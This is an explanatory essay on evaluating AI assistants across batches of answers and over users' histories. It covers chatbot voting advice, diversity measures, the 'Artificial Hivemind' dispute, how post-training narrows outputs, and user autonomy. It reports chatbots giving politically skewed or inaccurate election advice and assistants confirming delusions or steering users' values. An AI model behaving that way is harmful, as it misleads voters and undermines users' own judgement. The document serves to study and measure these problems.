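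Reviewers who look at larger units still need to check the smaller ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey about AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, recommends measuring both single steps and whole episodes. Step-by-step checks suit rules that must always hold, such as never leaking a secret. Whole-episode checks suit decisions about releasing a system for high-risk work, because an agent that looks safe on average can still take a rare series of steps that ends in catastrophe. The survey also suggests counting the steps until the first violation, to distinguish an agent that fails at once from one that fails gradually. Chatbot reviewers could similarly use a user's history to record whether a change occurred and when it began.

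### Writing the causal path and fixing the baseline

A causal path is a short chain of claims, each of which could be false. For the office with the monthly figures, the path might be that accurate summaries lead staff to check less, and less checking lets mistakes through. Reviewers can measure, for example, the share of summaries that staff check and the number of planted errors they catch. If staff check as often as before, the first claim is false and the reviewers can drop the path. Ibrahim and colleagues sort such measurements into changes in what people think and feel, changes in what they do, and qualities of the work they produce with the model.

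The choice of baseline can decide which faults a review is able to find. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash their views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy. Each person had stated a position on a scale from 1 to 11 and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini then had to recommend a party. To judge the advice, the researchers used *congruence*, the political scientists' term for how closely a voter agrees with a party:

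congruence = −Σ wᵢ·|xᵢ − zᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢ is the party's position according to expert surveys, and wᵢ is the importance of the issue to the voter. A voter at 9 on immigration who rates its importance as 4 loses 12 points for a party at 6. Perfect agreement gives zero.

Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini's advice with two baselines. The first was the party each person had actually voted for. Gemini did well by that standard, recommending a more congruent party for a slim majority and risking lower congruence for only a little over 10%. The second baseline was a simple model that recommends the party with the highest congruence. Gemini agreed with this model in just under 70% of cases, but it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. A reviewer reading one recommendation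 at a time would find mostly good matches and some debatable ones. To see that the advice leans in one direction, the reviewer would have to count recommendations across the whole population and compare them with the second baseline.

Reviewers should also decide what would count as worse before seeing any results. If they agree beforehand that recommending a party 1.25 times as often as the model is a fault, nobody can later explain away a ratio of 1.5. Both the threshold and the baseline are open to argument. Atkinson and Saproza point out that voters choose a party for reasons that go well beyond three issues.

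### Running the search on a larger unit

Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, put into practice Clarkson and Schneider's idea of running copies of a system side by side. They wanted to check neural networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. Their requirement was that any two similar people receive the same decision, which no single decision can violate. They therefore placed two copies of the network side by side to form a "product network". It takes both people's data as one combined input, x and x′, and no connection runs between the copies until a final layer, which computes

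|h(x) − h(x′)|,

where h is the network's decision, 0 or 1. The result is 0 if the decisions agree and 1 if they differ. The requirement on pairs has become an ordinary requirement on one network, that its output is never 1 for two similar people. Existing checking programs can then either prove that it holds or find two people whom the network treats differently.

Reviewers can build the same kind of combined run from a chatbot by asking it several questions and treating the batch of answers as a single output. They can then search adversarially for batches that people reject even though every answer scores highly. A user's history is already one long run, but to learn how the assistant affected the user, a reviewer would need to compare that history with the one the same user would have had without the assistant. Only one of the two ever happens, so researchers have to compare similar people,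 preferably after randomly assigning who gets the assistant.

Larger units make the search much harder. Khedr and Shoukry note that finding a pair that breaks their requirement is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A reviewer with 1,000 test questions can form 499,500 pairs and more than 10⁴¹ sets of twenty. Trying sets blindly is hopeless, so the reviewer should use the causal path to choose the questions and kinds of user where the good is most likely to be harmed. Khedr and Shoukry also divide the possible inputs into regions and report the share in which their checker found no violation. A chatbot review could similarly report its coverage by topic.

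A searcher who looks for unequal treatment may pick the worst pair out of millions, because one such pair establishes a breach. Picking answers this way would invalidate a test of diversity, because a determined searcher can always find twenty that look alike among 4,000 varied answers. In that test, the searcher may choose the questions, the users' circumstances and the settings, but must keep every answer the system gives. Similarly, a searcher may choose whose history to examine but must not leave out the weeks that went well.

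### An example: one assistant and a local vote

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its high street to cars, and 4,000 residents ask the same assistant for the arguments. This is realistic, since several American voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) said they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage.

Reviewers should first check single answers for mistakes, which are common. A study of seven chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Reviewers need local knowledge to check answers about local matters. The Dutch government warned in a reply to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2026)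 that AI voting aids give answers that often look right at first but are neither accurate nor neutral. A Dutch broadcaster had reported that one such aid recommended parties that weren't standing.

Now suppose that every answer is accurate and gives two arguments on each side. The five steps would go as follows.

The reviewers list two candidate goods. One is the range of arguments in the town's debate, which they include on theoretical grounds. The other is residents' freedom to make up their own minds, which they include because one resident complained of feeling steered.

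Reviewers can see the range of arguments only in a batch of answers to different residents. Steering could show in one resident's history, but slight steering might show only across the population of voters.

The assistant gives everyone the same four arguments, and residents repeat them in letters and at meetings. Nobody raises a pharmacist's point that disabled customers would lose access to the shop, so the council designs the scheme without considering it. The reviewers can check the second step, whether residents repeat the assistant's arguments, by comparing letters from residents who used the assistant with letters from those who didn't.

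Before the campaign, residents' written submissions to the council contained twelve distinct arguments, six on each side. The reviewers use these as the baseline and agree that the assistant does worse if more than three of the twelve are missing from a batch of twenty answers.

A searcher varies the wording of the question, the neighbourhood and the resident's stated leaning, and keeps every answer. The reviewers read twenty answers alongside twenty shortened submissions, without being told which are which.

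One version of the assistant might give the same two arguments on each side every time, while another picks two at random from the six on each side. A reviewer who sees one answer can't tell which version wrote it. In twenty answers from the first version, eight arguments never appear. In twenty from the second, the chance that a given argument is missing is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%, so all twelve appear more than 99% of the time. Reviewers who see the whole batch can reject the first version even if they accept every answer in it, and the developer can learn from their reason ("nobody mentions the pharmacy") what the objective leaves out.

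The second version isn't necessarily better. If the four usual arguments are by far the strongest, a resident who receives four weak ones gets worse advice, and the reviewers have to weigh that loss against the gain in variety.

Reviewing the batch also can't show whether the assistant influences the vote. If the assistant moves 3% of its 4,000 users from No to Yes, 120 people change sides and the margin shifts by 240 votes, enough to decide a close result. To detect that shift, researchers would need to compare users with similar residents who didn't ask the assistant.

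### Asking "what if everyone received this answer?"

A reviewer might try to avoid this work by looking at one answer and asking, "What if everyone received this?" Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models suggests the related exercise of imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Asking the question takes little effort and helps reviewers notice one-sided steering. If an answer about the high street ends by urging a Yes vote, a reviewer who pictures 4,000 copies will see a problem that looked trivial in one.

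The question fails for balanced answers. A reviewer who pictures 4,000 copies of a fair, accurate answer sees 4,000 well-informed residents and approves. A stricter reviewer might object that the town would hear only four arguments. Any single answer given to everyone lacks variety, so that reviewer would have to reject every answer from both versions of the assistant, including the version that covers all twelve arguments. Neither reviewer can tell the two versions apart, because an answer doesn't show how often the assistant gives it.

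Gemini's voting advice exposes the same weakness. If everyone in Germany were told to vote for the same party, the result would be alarming whichever party it was, so a reviewer who asks the question would reject good recommendations along with bad ones. A better question is "What if everyone received whatever this system would give them?" To answer it, the reviewer needs a sample of what the system gives to different people, and so again has to review a batch.

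### Ways the procedure can fail

Reviewers sometimes receive a long conversation but judge only its final reply. Li and colleagues point out that this can't support a claim about sustained use, however many turns the sample contains. A reviewer who reads thirty messages about a quarrel and rates the last one has judged a single output with a long prompt. The rating form has to cover the whole conversation, for example by asking whether the assistant grew more certain without new evidence or stopped mentioning other explanations. Li and colleagues suggest varying the order of the user's disclosures, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. Their suggestions also require access to private histories, so they want reviewers to collect as little data as possible, obtain consent and limit how long they keep it.

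Simulated users cause a different problem, because they may not behave like real people. Collecting a year of real conversations takes a year, so researchers often have one language model play the user while another plays the assistant. Replaying old human messages doesn't work, because a recorded "yes" or "that one" makes no sense once the assistant asks a different question, as *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) explains. That paper treats a simulated user as a measuring instrument that researchers should specify and validate before relying on its conversations. As recently as 2025, *SimulatorArena* reported finding no benchmark that systematically tested whether simulators are good stand-ins for people, and introduced one for that reason.

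The results so far are discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with human users. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so no single correction would fix the scores. The simulators were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

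These faults matter even more for aggregate goods. If the simulated users all write alike, an assistant may give uniform answers because it received uniform questions, and reviewers assessing diversity would wrongly blame the assistant. A simulated user that never gets frustrated won't abandon an assistant it no longer trusts. Li and colleagues accept simulated users for exploring how a system behaves, but they insist that simulated distress, trust or dependence can't establish that the same effects occur in people.

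Reviewers can also end up judging a summary instead of the facts it summarises. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' top choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV received about 30% of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%. A reviewer who read only that the advice was split fairly evenly between right and left would have approved it. Yet the University of Amsterdam (2025) notes that several parties hardly appeared in the advice, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

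Reviewers who receive a population summary should be able to read a random sample of the answers behind any figure and see the figures for different groups of users. Li and colleagues caution that badly designed subgroup comparisons produce unreliable findings, so the reviewers should choose the groups in advance. The organiser can also test the reviewers by including summaries of batches known to be faulty, such as twenty near-copies of one essay. If the reviewers approve those too, their approval of the real system is weak evidence that the system is good.

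## Measuring diversity of views across many outputs

Reviewers who read a batch of answers side by side may agree that the range of views looks narrow, but they need a number to compare it with a baseline or an earlier version of the system. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the variety of species in two forests, and AI researchers have borrowed their formulas. The formulas are easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide which answers express the same view and what to compare the result with.

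### Turning a batch of answers into a number

Suppose reviewers want to know what a chatbot tells people about compulsory voting. They ask many times, in words real users would choose, starting a new conversation each time and keeping every answer. Someone then labels the view in each answer. In this example, 80% of the answers favour compulsory voting, 10% oppose it and 10% propose making election day a public holiday instead.

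The simplest measure is the chance that two answers picked at random express the same view. If pᵢ is the share of answers that express view i, then

chance of agreement = Σ pᵢ².

In this batch, the chance that two users get the same view is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, or about two in three. Dividing 1 by this chance gives the *effective number of views*, which is how many equally common views would give the same chance of agreement. Three equally common views have a one-in-three chance of agreement and an effective number of 3. This batch also contains three views, but its effective number is only 1/0.66, or about 1.52.

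Another effective number comes from entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

by taking its exponential, exp(H). The batch has an entropy of 0.64 and an effective number of 1.89. Entropy alone is hard to interpret because it grows with the logarithm of the number of views. Going from 10 equally common views to 20 raises entropy only from 2.3 to 3.0, while its exponential doubles.

| Shares of the views | Chance of agreement | Inverse of that chance | Exponential of entropy |
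|---|---|---|---|
| Three views at 33.3% each | 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 0.66 | 1.52 | 1.89 |
| One view at 80%, twenty at 1% each | 0.64 | 1.56 | 3.00 |

Squaring a small share makes it tiny, so the twenty rare views in the last row barely affect the inverse, but they considerably affect the exponential of entropy. The inverse suits reviewers who care about what most users hear, and the exponential suits those who want minority positions to appear at all. Reviewers should choose a measure before they see the results, because the two measures can give different answers about which of two systems is more diverse.

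Evaluators who report an effective number of views should also publish the share of answers expressing each view. A chatbot that favours compulsory voting in 80% of its answers has the same effective number as one that opposes it in 80%. An effective number of 3 can describe three equally common views or one dominant view with a long tail of rarer ones.

In a small batch, summing the squares of the observed shares overstates agreement because it counts each answer as agreeing with itself. Reviewers can avoid this by counting only pairs of separate answers. If 20 answers split 16, 2 and 2 among three views, then 16 × 15 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 244 of the 380 ordered pairs agree, so the agreement rate is 0.64 rather than 0.66.

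Labelling answers needs as much care as choosing a formula. If a labeller treats "it raises turnout" and "more people would vote" as two arguments, the batch will look more varied than it is. Two people should label a sample independently, without knowing which system wrote each answer, and report how often they agree. They also need a rule for answers that present several views. They can label the whole combination, so that a hundred copies of a two-sided essay count as one view, or count each view separately, which would make the same copies look diverse.

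### How many answers to read

If a view appears in 5% of answers, reviewers need to read 59 answers to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it. The chance of missing it is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, after 58 answers, and 4.8% after 59. If there are two such views, reviewers need 72 answers to have the same chance of seeing both.

Estimating the share of answers that express a view takes far more answers than finding the view once. If 3 of 59 answers express a view, its true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. Estimating a 5% share to within two percentage points takes about 460 answers.

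These figures assume that the answers are independent draws from what users receive. If reviewers collect ten answers to each of six wordings, and the wording largely determines the view, they learn little more from the 60 answers than they would from six. Using many wordings, with few answers to each, is better.

Reading the same number of answers from two systems can also mislead. Fifty answers may reveal everything a narrow system has to offer but only part of what a varied one does, so the comparison understates the difference. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, correct for this by estimating *coverage*, the chance that the next item belongs to a category already in the sample. If n is the number of items, f₁ the number of categories that appear once and f₂ the number that appear twice, then

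coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂).

If 100 answers contain ten views that appear once and five that appear twice, coverage is about 90%, so roughly one further answer in ten would express a new view. To compare two systems, researchers randomly drop answers from the better-covered sample until both have the same coverage.

### Why similarity scores need a baseline

Labelling thousands of answers is slow, so many researchers measure similarity automatically. An *embedding* model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers or more, placing texts with related meanings close together. The similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their lists u and v:

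similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Averaging the scores over all pairs of answers gives one figure for the batch and requires no labels.

Two texts can score as similar without expressing the same view. Wright and colleagues compared the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with the statement that he is not, and found a similarity of 0.94. Answers for and against compulsory voting could likewise score as nearly identical. Style can also distort the scores. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, first tried embeddings on free-form answers, and the model ernie-4.5 appeared to have the most unusual content. The difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When Parikh restricted every model to one word, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half.

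A similarity of 0.8 therefore means little until reviewers know how similar two different views on the same question would be. A dispute over the best-known study of sameness in language models depends on this baseline.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations. These are questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers tested more than 70 models on 100 of the questions and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of random variation.

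For each model and question, the researchers averaged the similarity between pairs of the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In a two-dimensional plot of the metaphors about time, the answers from all 25 models formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

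Answers to unrelated questions had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. Jiang and colleagues describe this comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a more closely matched baseline changes the comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject, a language and often a length, so they will be more alike than answers to two different questions, whoever writes them.

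Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues had shared answers from 43 of the original models with them. To identify different ideas, they had a language model label the answers to 15 questions and, separately, a clustering program group the answers to 50. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 using the labels and 0.72 using the clusters. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

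The models do repeat themselves, but the comparison with unrelated questions greatly exaggerates how much. When Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61% of their pairs still exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The metaphors about time show why reviewers should look at the shares behind a summary. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and labelled what each one compared time to. It was a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original models' answers, the shares were 90.2% for a river and 3.3% for weaving. Both sets have one dominant idea and many rare ones, so the answers are still highly concentrated, but they don't form the two groups in the plot. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

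The effective number depended heavily on the rule for counting answers that offered a choice of metaphors. It was 6.23 when every metaphor in all 750 answers was counted, and 1.86 when only the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor were counted. Without the counting rule, the two figures could support opposite conclusions about the same models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt could increase variety. Jiang and colleagues had called for solutions in training after their sampling method failed to restore much variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that other evidence gives no reason to think that method increases variety at all, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They tried five new wordings, one of which asked the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. That wording more than tripled one embedding-based measure of spread,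 but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled. Reviewers who relied on embeddings alone would have greatly overestimated the increase in the variety of ideas.

Parikh found a similar limit with a panel of 44 models. Asking for "an unusual fruit" instead of "a fruit" raised the number of different answers from 4 to 12, but durian became the new favourite, with 44% of all responses.

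Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. They leave open whether the new wordings made the metaphors worse and, above all, how varied human answers would be. Comparing time to a river is one of the oldest metaphors, so many human writers might choose it too. They ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Anyone who needs a human baseline today has the same problem, which makes answers collected before chatbots became common valuable.

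### Comparing models with people

Parikh's census uses such answers. It also avoids embeddings by asking for a single word, so two answers either match or don't. Parikh put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees. In 28 categories, one word made up at least 80% of answers. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

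For 20 of the categories, psychologists had published data on the examples people give first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's first answers. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it appeared in just 3 of 828 model answers.

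Those percentages combine repetition by each model with agreement between models, whereas each person answered once. Parikh therefore counted each model once per category, using its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. So a user who asks three chatbots to get a wider range of suggestions may gain little from the second and third.

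The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates, surveyed around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could. Parikh expects that a broader group would have varied even more, which would widen the gap between people and models. The census is strong evidence that models share favourites more than people do, but weaker evidence about views, since a chatbot's preference for oaks is little guide to how it treats compulsory voting.

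### Comparing models with a web search

Wright and colleagues, a team led from the University of Copenhagen, examined longer answers from 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. They chose 155 topics, from nuclear weapons and free speech to the Falklands War, and put each into 200 requests based on real users' wording, such as a request for an essay. This produced 1.7 million answers, which a language model broke down into 70 million separate claims.

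The researchers used a program to check whether one claim followed from another. They counted two claims as the same if each followed from the other, so a statement and its denial counted as different. They equalised coverage as far as they could, then calculated the exponential of entropy. Their baseline was the claims on the first 40 web pages that Google returned for the topic's name.

Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the search. GPT-5, the most varied model, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, while the search had 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but GPT-5's figure is only about 16% lower than the search's. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages had lower coverage than the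 models' answers, so more of their claims remained uncounted.

The baseline calls for some caution because it represents what many people could find collectively by reading 40 pages, which hardly any individual does. Wright and colleagues also did not check accuracy, so a false claim on a web page adds as much to the measured diversity of the search as a true one. The result supports a conclusion about how wide a range of information is available, but judging how much of it is worth having would require a separate check.

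In every family except Qwen, newer models generally produced a wider range of claims than older ones. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. Letting a model consult web pages before answering raised the average effective number from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. When the researchers applied average embedding similarity to the same answers, most of these differences disappeared, including the general improvement over time.

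Parikh finds no such improvement in one-word answers. Across releases, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the answers that other models give, while some recent Claude models moved away. When Parikh compared only models of a similar tier, the panel showed no clear trend. Both results can be true, because a newer model may include more facts in its essays about trees and still answer "oak" whenever it has to choose one. For diversity of views, reviewers would want to measure both the range of arguments across long answers and the position each answer finally supports.

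Total diversity can also rise while some groups' knowledge remains missing. Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and the reverse was true for none. The researchers asked only in English, so the finding applies to people who ask in English.

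### Where training narrows the answers

Scoring outputs one at a time can eliminate a view, as the earlier derivation showed, but much of the narrowing of views happens before developers use any scores. After a model has learned to predict text from a huge collection, developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. They later train it on people's preferences and then, for many recent models, use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

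*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the diversity of answers from Olmo 3, a small open model, through these stages. Olmo 3's developers released two versions of it after each stage, one trained to reason at length ("Think") and one trained to answer directly ("Instruct"). They also released versions that went straight to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues took 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

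| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | Learning from preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from examples written by just two other models, while the Instruct version's examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why Think lost so much more diversity in the first stage. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct on top of the fine-tuned Think model, so part of Instruct's advantage is a recovery from an earlier loss. Switching off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore its diversity. The versions that skipped imitation kept most of their variety but were much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school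 mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Parikh's one-word test points to the same stage. A larger Olmo model gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time before fine-tuning, 54% afterwards, and only slightly more, 57%, after the later stages. But a model that has not been fine-tuned often fails to answer the question, so Parikh also measured the probability that such models assigned to each popular answer. They already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, so fine-tuning increased how often the models gave an answer they already favoured.

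Fortier, Chen and West tested this idea in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026). They fine-tuned a Llama model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, and then asked it for metaphors about time, doubt and other topics. For most topics, one comparison was clearly the most common, although none of these comparisons had been in the examples. They then added a single example for each topic. When the example used the comparison that was already most common, that comparison grew to between 48% and 92% of answers. When the example compared the topic to food, the model did not adopt the comparison, and 48% of its metaphors about time still featured a river. The researchers had to repeat a food metaphor about time five to seven times before the model adopted it.

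A model's answers can become less varied even without fine-tuning. The original Llama model gave varied answers when prompted simply to complete a metaphor about time, but 87% of its answers mentioned a river when the prompt began with a cheerful phrase typical of an assistant.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies sameness already present in the original model, so more varied training examples may not directly fix it. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from more sources. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the original model's preferences appear to determine which answer dominates, and the examples affect how much it dominates. Fortier and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments on one small model and five topics, so their doubt about varied examples is a reasonable hypothesis rather than an established limit.

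Scoring different views equally only preserves the starting model's mix of views, and that model has usually already been fine-tuned. The mix may not be fair, so reviewers should measure diversity after every training stage.

It is also hard to get reward models to give equally good answers equal scores. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of several reward models. The scores matched human judgement less well among answers that people rated about equally good. Some of that drop is statistical, because correlations weaken when the items differ less. The drop still matters, because small, arbitrary differences in score among such answers can remove a view.

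### What people write with a model's help

People's work can be more varied than the suggestions they get from a chatbot, because they reject some suggestions, rewrite others and add ideas of their own. Suppose pupils would divide equally among three arguments if they worked alone, and a chatbot divides its suggestions 80%, 10% and 10%. If 40% of pupils take the chatbot's argument and the rest use their own, the essays divide 52%, 24% and 24%. The effective number of arguments, which is the inverse of the chance that two randomly chosen essays make the same argument, is then 2.59. It would be 3 if all the pupils worked alone, and it is 1.52 for the chatbot's suggestions, so measuring only the suggestions would exaggerate the loss of diversity in the essays.

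Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared people writing with and without a model. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Each writer worked under all three conditions in random order, so differences between writers could not explain the result. When using a model, writers could request five possible continuations at any point and had to do so at least five times per essay.

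The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the models supplied roughly a third of the finished text. Padmakumar and He summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than those written alone. Those essays also contained a smaller proportion of distinct key points, 74% against 79% at one setting of the program that grouped them.

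The recording software logged every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the writers' words from the models'. The writers' contributions were as varied as before, and the extra similarity came from InstructGPT's text. This suggests that the writers kept their own ideas but had less space for them. The effect was modest, about an 8% rise in overlap, and was measured with an early model that completed passages inside a text box. A chatbot that writes the whole first draft could have a larger effect because its draft sets the argument before the user writes anything.

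A second experiment, published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, found the same tension in fiction. According to Parikh, writers with help from GPT-4 wrote stories that were better but more alike. A reviewer who judged those stories one at a time would have noticed the improvement but not the similarity.

Researchers who repeat such experiments with current models should let participants use the assistant as they normally would. Requiring five requests per essay ensures there is something to measure, but it may overstate the effect on people who would have asked once or not at all. Researchers should also measure each group's finished work as a set.

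### When less diversity is no loss

If a thousand people ask a chatbot when the Berlin Wall fell, it should tell all of them 1989, so an effective number of 1 is ideal for that question. Part of any fall in diversity during training may therefore be an improvement, because the model makes fewer mistakes.

Reviewers can distinguish the loss of good answers from the loss of mistakes by measuring diversity twice, once among all answers and once among the acceptable ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its answers and by method B in another 30%, and makes four different mistakes in 10% each. The effective number is 4.5 for all answers and 2 for the correct ones. If training removes the mistakes and leaves the methods evenly balanced, the overall number falls to 2, but nothing of value is lost. If training also removes method B, the number for correct answers falls to 1,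 which shows that a valid method was lost.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost diversity was a narrowing among correct answers, using six sets of tasks with checkable answers. The share was less than 10% on one set of programming problems and 38% on another, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 83% for tasks that required following precise instructions about format. For essays and contested questions, no automatic check can identify the acceptable answers, so people have to decide which views are reasonable before anyone counts them.

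A factual question that calls for an explanation can have more than one good answer. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* points out that a system can be correct and still narrow people's access to knowledge if it always presents the same framing or line of reasoning. Everyone who asks why the Berlin Wall fell might receive an accurate account of Soviet policy and never hear about the protests in East Germany. For such questions, reviewers can hold the facts fixed and label the explanation each answer gives.

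The value of agreement also depends on the quality of the shared answer. Karouzos and colleagues took the most frequent of 16 answers, a common way to improve accuracy. On school mathematics, this raised the original Olmo model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, but added only 0.4 for Think, whose answers were nearly all alike. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, it made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

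## Measuring users' autonomy over time

Reviewers can measure the diversity of a batch of answers in an afternoon, but measuring autonomy takes longer because it requires studying one person's history. The person in the earlier example has spent two years asking an assistant about meals, a message to a sister and a job offer. Researchers can measure whether this person's choices express their own values, whether they can still make such decisions unaided, and whether they could stop using the assistant, but each measurement needs different data.

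| Question | Data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Do the choices express the person's own values? | Values the person recorded away from the assistant, later choices, and whether the person still endorses them | The person's earlier choices, or those of similar people who decided without the assistant |
| Can the person do the task unaided? | Scores on a test without the assistant | People who practised without it, preferably after random assignment |
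| Can the person stop using the system? | Use after a study ends, attempts to cut down, distress during a break | People with less exposure, or people giving up some other daily habit |

A single autonomy score would hide important differences, because a person can be autonomous in one respect and not in another. A translator might choose projects by their own priorities and translate well alone, but panic whenever the assistant is down. A tourist with a navigation app may be unable to read a map and still go exactly where they want. Someone who uses an assistant once a year, and could easily give it up, might still let it persuade them to pursue a career they don't want.

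### What single conversations reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead people away from their own values. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't match their values.

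They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts their view of reality. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment, which distorts a value judgement. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position, which distorts an action if they submit it.

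A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured *potential*, or whether a conversation was the kind that could cause such distortions. They rated the potential for each type of distortion as absent, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
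|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

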